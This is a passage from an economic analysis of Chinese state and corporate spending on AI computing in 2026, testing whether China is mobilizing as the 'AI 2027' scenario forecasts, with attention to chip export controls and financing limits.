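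The policy-finance row is zero in the low case because the national policy vehicle may not have paid for its share of the Wuxi factory. The high case assigns a tenth of the 800-billion-yuan program to chips and AI. It also counts all the money that state-owned companies put into DeepSeek's second round as state-directed, although several of them had commercial reasons to invest.

The table has no row for central government bonds. Official accounts of the projects that received bond money in 2026 do not list computing, but they are incomplete. If computing received as much unreported money from special bonds as city pipes did, 160 billion yuan, the high case would rise to 533 billion yuan, or 0.38 percent of GDP. That total happens to be close to the broadest reading of Bank of America's forecast for 2025.

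If the draft data-center plan is carried out, most of its 400 billion yuan a year would go through the telecom operators, so that figure should replace the operators' row in the table. The total would then be 417 billion yuan in the low case and 678 billion in the high case, or 0.30 to 0.48 percent of GDP. The high figure still counts some money twice if the plan draws on the same state funds and policy banks. Even so, the plan is the only known proposal that could raise Chinese state spending on AI to the level of the Manhattan Project.

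### The gap with American companies

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend up to $740 billion (about 5 trillion yuan) in 2026, according to figures Fortune reported in October. Rhodium Group's forecast for China is 19 percent of that amount, the high case for Chinese state spending is 7 percent, and the draft plan's yearly average is 8 percent. Trivium China (2026) made a similar comparison for the draft plan and called its headline number "peanuts".

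The American companies are spending without a government order, so their spending measures the competition China faces but is a poor guide to what a mobilization would cost. The gap is smaller relative to GDP, but still large. The four companies will spend a little over 2 percent of American GDP, while Rhodium Group forecasts Chinese spending of about 0.7 percent of China's GDP.

Chinese spending has nonetheless exceeded the forecast behind *AI 2027*. Dean's worldwide figures imply about $72 billion of Chinese spending in 2026 and $120 billion in 2027, while Rhodium Group expects $139 billion in 2026. The four American companies alone will also exceed the $600 billion that Dean expected for the whole world, so China's relative position has not improved on this measure. China's high spending came from competition between companies, without the national effort that the scenario describes, so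 the total alone is not evidence that the mobilization is ahead of schedule.

### Testing the four signs

Yearly state-directed spending is below the historical threshold of 0.4 percent of GDP, or 560 billion yuan. Even the high case is 187 billion yuan short, though that is not a safe margin if Bank of America's forecast for 2025 was right. Beijing's public messages also point toward restraint. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026) reports that an official Party publication warned in November 2026 against investing in data centers without enough demand.

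State funding partly meets the scenarios' requirement for fast disbursement. Policy banks began paying out this year's 800-billion-yuan program in September and could finish within months, which is as fast as a crash program requires. But only a tiny part of that money is known to have gone to chips or AI. Beijing did set up Big Fund III for chips, but its owners have up to ten years to pay in their capital, and the fund has announced deals worth about 4 percent of that capital.

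China has not centralized its AI compute to the degree described in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, the collective uses almost half of the country's AI compute from the start. Ning reports that China Mobile has 92.5 exaflops of AI computing capacity, China Telecom 91 and China Unicom 45, including capacity they rent. If all three figures are for 16-bit operations, as China Mobile's is, they add up to 14 percent of the official national total at the end of 2025. The government owns all three operators and could order them to pool their servers, but their combined capacity would still be far below the share in the scenario.

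The private companies also continue to compete for chips. Tencent may buy more from Enflame, a chipmaker it partly owns, while Alibaba favors its own chip unit and ByteDance combines its own designs with chips from Huawei and Cambricon, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). If one authority had been allocating the country's chips, the companies would have had few such choices in December 2026. Beijing does influence what they buy, as Feng reported that ByteDance was giving domestic chips a larger share of its budget partly in response to the government's call.

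The criterion of state control over leading developers is met only in its weaker forms. State investors have been buying shares in several of them. China Daily reported that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi chatbot, has added a Beijing city AI fund, a fund under Shanghai's Guosheng Group and China Mobile as shareholders. In May 2026, DeepSeek's potential investors included state-backed funds but no foreign ones, according to Caixin Global (2026). Deciding who may own a company gives a government some power over it, but most state investors in DeepSeek have no votes, and the developers have not merged or begun to share model weights on government orders. Many Chinese companies publish their weights for anyone to use, but they do this as a business strategy, and it helps American rivals as much as Chinese ones.

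Kyle Chan, who led the RAND study, wrote in *China's AI industrial policy* (2025) that some companies, including DeepSeek, want to win the race to AGI but that policymakers do not share this focus. He repeated the point about policymakers to Congress in April 2026. Johnson's opposing essay, published by the Jamestown Foundation (2025), describes a "new national system" in which the state builds computing centers and funds research, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are expected to turn breakthroughs into products at scale. The state does build the centers and fund the research, but the companies' separate budgets and rival chip suppliers in 2026 are hard to reconcile with central direction.

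### Could the rest be hidden?

China may spend money on AI that no public record shows, particularly through the military. No reliable figure for military spending on AI computing is available. The national science budget is also large enough to contain a big undisclosed program. Beijing set aside 1.24 trillion yuan for science and technology in 2025, according to China Banking News. The 187 billion yuan missing from the high case is 15 percent of that.

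Hardware is harder to conceal than spending. At Dean's price of $20,000 per H100-equivalent, 187 billion yuan would buy nearly 1.4 million units, more than 60 percent of all the AI computing capacity in China's official count for June 2026. A secret program of that size would take chips that Tencent, ByteDance and others are trying to buy, and it would need well over a gigawatt of power. Growing demand for AI services already explains the current chip shortage, though such a program would be expected to cause one too. The shortage also extends to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which the military could hardly be using up.

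A hidden program for research or chip-making tools is more plausible than a hidden giant data center, because engineers' salaries and laboratories leave fewer traces. Such spending could bring the total closer to the 0.4 percent threshold, but it would do little to help China in a contest decided in 2027 or 2028.

### Do lower costs close the gap?

Data centers generally cost less to build and run in China than in America because labor, components and construction are cheaper and local governments offer incentives, according to the trade publication Capacity. Goldman Sachs argues that comparing the two countries' capital spending therefore understates China's computing infrastructure, and estimates that China's data-center capacity in mid-2025 was 60 percent of the American level.

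Data-center capacity is a poor proxy for computing power because much of it holds no AI chips. Published estimates of China's capacity also differ by a factor of 15, according to Everlyn and colleagues, who put it at a little over 40 percent of the American total.

For AI data centers, chip prices matter more than construction costs. Suppose an American data center costs 100, with 70 for servers and 30 for the building and power supply. A Chinese company that halves the cost of the building and power supply saves 15. But if export controls raise the price of its computing hardware by 60 percent, as the AI Futures Project estimated, its servers cost 112 instead of 70. It then pays 127 in total for the same computing power.

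Low costs matter more for chip factories and research, which employ many Chinese engineers. They affect the comparison with GDP less than the comparison in dollars, because Chinese GDP is also measured in Chinese prices. A program that takes 0.27 percent of GDP therefore uses about 0.27 percent of what the economy produces. The high case would match the Manhattan Project in real terms only if the goods and labor used for AI were a third cheaper, relative to everything else in the economy, than those used for the Manhattan Project.

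### Private money alongside state money

Supporters of guidance funds argue that a small state stake attracts a much larger amount of private investment. In DeepSeek's second funding round, other investors put in 2.7 yuan for each yuan from state investors, but this ratio is no evidence that the state money attracted the rest. DeepSeek was turning investors away, and most of the private money would surely have come without any state investors.

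In the wider market, the state has mostly replaced private investors. According to Wang, state-owned capital made up 82 percent of new commitments to Chinese venture funds in 2024, when private fundraising was at its lowest. Foreign investors had left because of tension with Washington, and new Chinese rules had cut off much of the domestic private money. Stanford University's AI Index, cited by Lee, put private AI investment in 2025 at $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States.

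The market did recover in early 2026. Lee reports that Chinese AI start-ups raised more than 110 billion yuan in the first quarter, up 185 percent from a year earlier. State money may have reassured some private investors, but investors also press start-ups for quick returns. Wang found that more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include a buy-back clause, and founders are often personally liable for the payment, which makes long, risky research less attractive.

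Private investment that follows state funding should not all be counted as state-directed when judging whether China has mobilized, because the money still belongs to private investors, who can withdraw it. Counting it all would also mean including spending by ByteDance and Tencent, and by that standard the United States would have mobilized for AI years ago.

### Are chips the real limit?

The most important objection is that China could not turn much more money into computing power. If so, modest state spending would be weak evidence of Beijing's ambitions, because even a government that wanted to race would have little to spend extra money on.

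American policy in 2026 has both eased and tightened the limit. In August, Nvidia began shipping China the H200, a more capable successor to the H100 chip, according to Rhodium Group. In November, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced Nvidia computing in overseas data centers, most of them in Southeast Asia, ChinaTechNews reported. Chinese developers had relied on these data centers to train their best models. The new rules also closed a route that had let some Chinese chip designers use advanced factories abroad without individual export licenses. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC suspended some of their orders for advanced chips and steered the designers toward much older production processes.

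The effects appeared within weeks. Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) fell behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Tencent, which had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, may move up to half of its budget for Nvidia hardware and rentals to Chinese suppliers. Its president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

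Chinese factories cannot easily fill the gap. Rhodium Group found that SMIC increased its supply of AI chips in 2026, but ChinaTechNews reports that the company has faced limits on expanding output and that domestic production cannot keep up with demand. No unit figures for Chinese output in 2026 are available. For 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated output at 805,000 Huawei chips, which would have the computing power of about 580,000 H100s. At Dean's price, these would be worth 78 billion yuan.

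Spending under the draft data-center plan could far exceed the supply of domestic chips. If 60 percent of the plan's 400 billion yuan a year went to servers and Chinese suppliers provided 80 percent of those, the state would order 192 billion yuan of domestic hardware every year. That is about two and a half times the value of everything Huawei shipped in 2025, and private companies want the same chips. Until factories expand, much of the extra spending would raise prices or divert chips from other buyers.

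A shortage of high-bandwidth memory can also limit the output of finished AI chips, even when a factory has made enough processors. Output figures for Chinese high-bandwidth memory are not available either. Feng linked ByteDance's larger budget partly to rising memory costs, so part of its additional 40 billion yuan, and therefore part of the growth in Chinese capital spending, covers higher prices for the same hardware.

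The limit on chips makes yearly spending a weaker test of Beijing's intentions and centralization a stronger one. When chips are scarce, a government that wants to advance quickly in AI gains most by taking control of the chips already in the country, as in *AI 2027*, which costs little. Beijing has had a strong reason to take control of them since November at the latest. One month is too short to judge its response to the new American rule, but the shortage of advanced chips was already visible by July.

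Logan Wright, a co-author of Rhodium Group's survey, thinks financing "will be probably more decisive" than chips in the long run (Stan, 2026, *China's AI financing gap*). Revenue from the companies' AI laboratories covers less than 8 percent of this year's spending. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, the cash left after operating costs and investment, fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company cannot afford to train the largest models.

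So far, the companies have raised money from other sources. Alibaba sold about $10.2 billion of new shares, and ByteDance signed a $29.6 billion loan agreement, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти залучають понад $50 млрд на розвиток ШІ* (2026). ByteDance's loan roughly equals its revised budget for the whole year. Share sales will be harder if the stock market stays weak. Stan reports that the STAR 50, an index of Chinese technology shares, fell 43 percent between late July and late November.

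Forecasts for 2027 already look uncertain. In September, Rhodium Group expected AI capital spending to grow another 39 percent, to more than 1.2 trillion yuan. After the November rule, three sources told ChinaTechNews that total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers would slow, and one expected Tencent to spend less than in 2026. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centers. These later reports deserve more weight because they reflect the new rule.

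If private spending falls, the state's share will rise even without a new program. Beijing could also spend more, and Rhodium Group expects any more aggressive state investment to go mainly to chips and much less to the developers of leading models. That money would ease the shortage only as fast as SMIC and the memory makers can build and equip new production lines.
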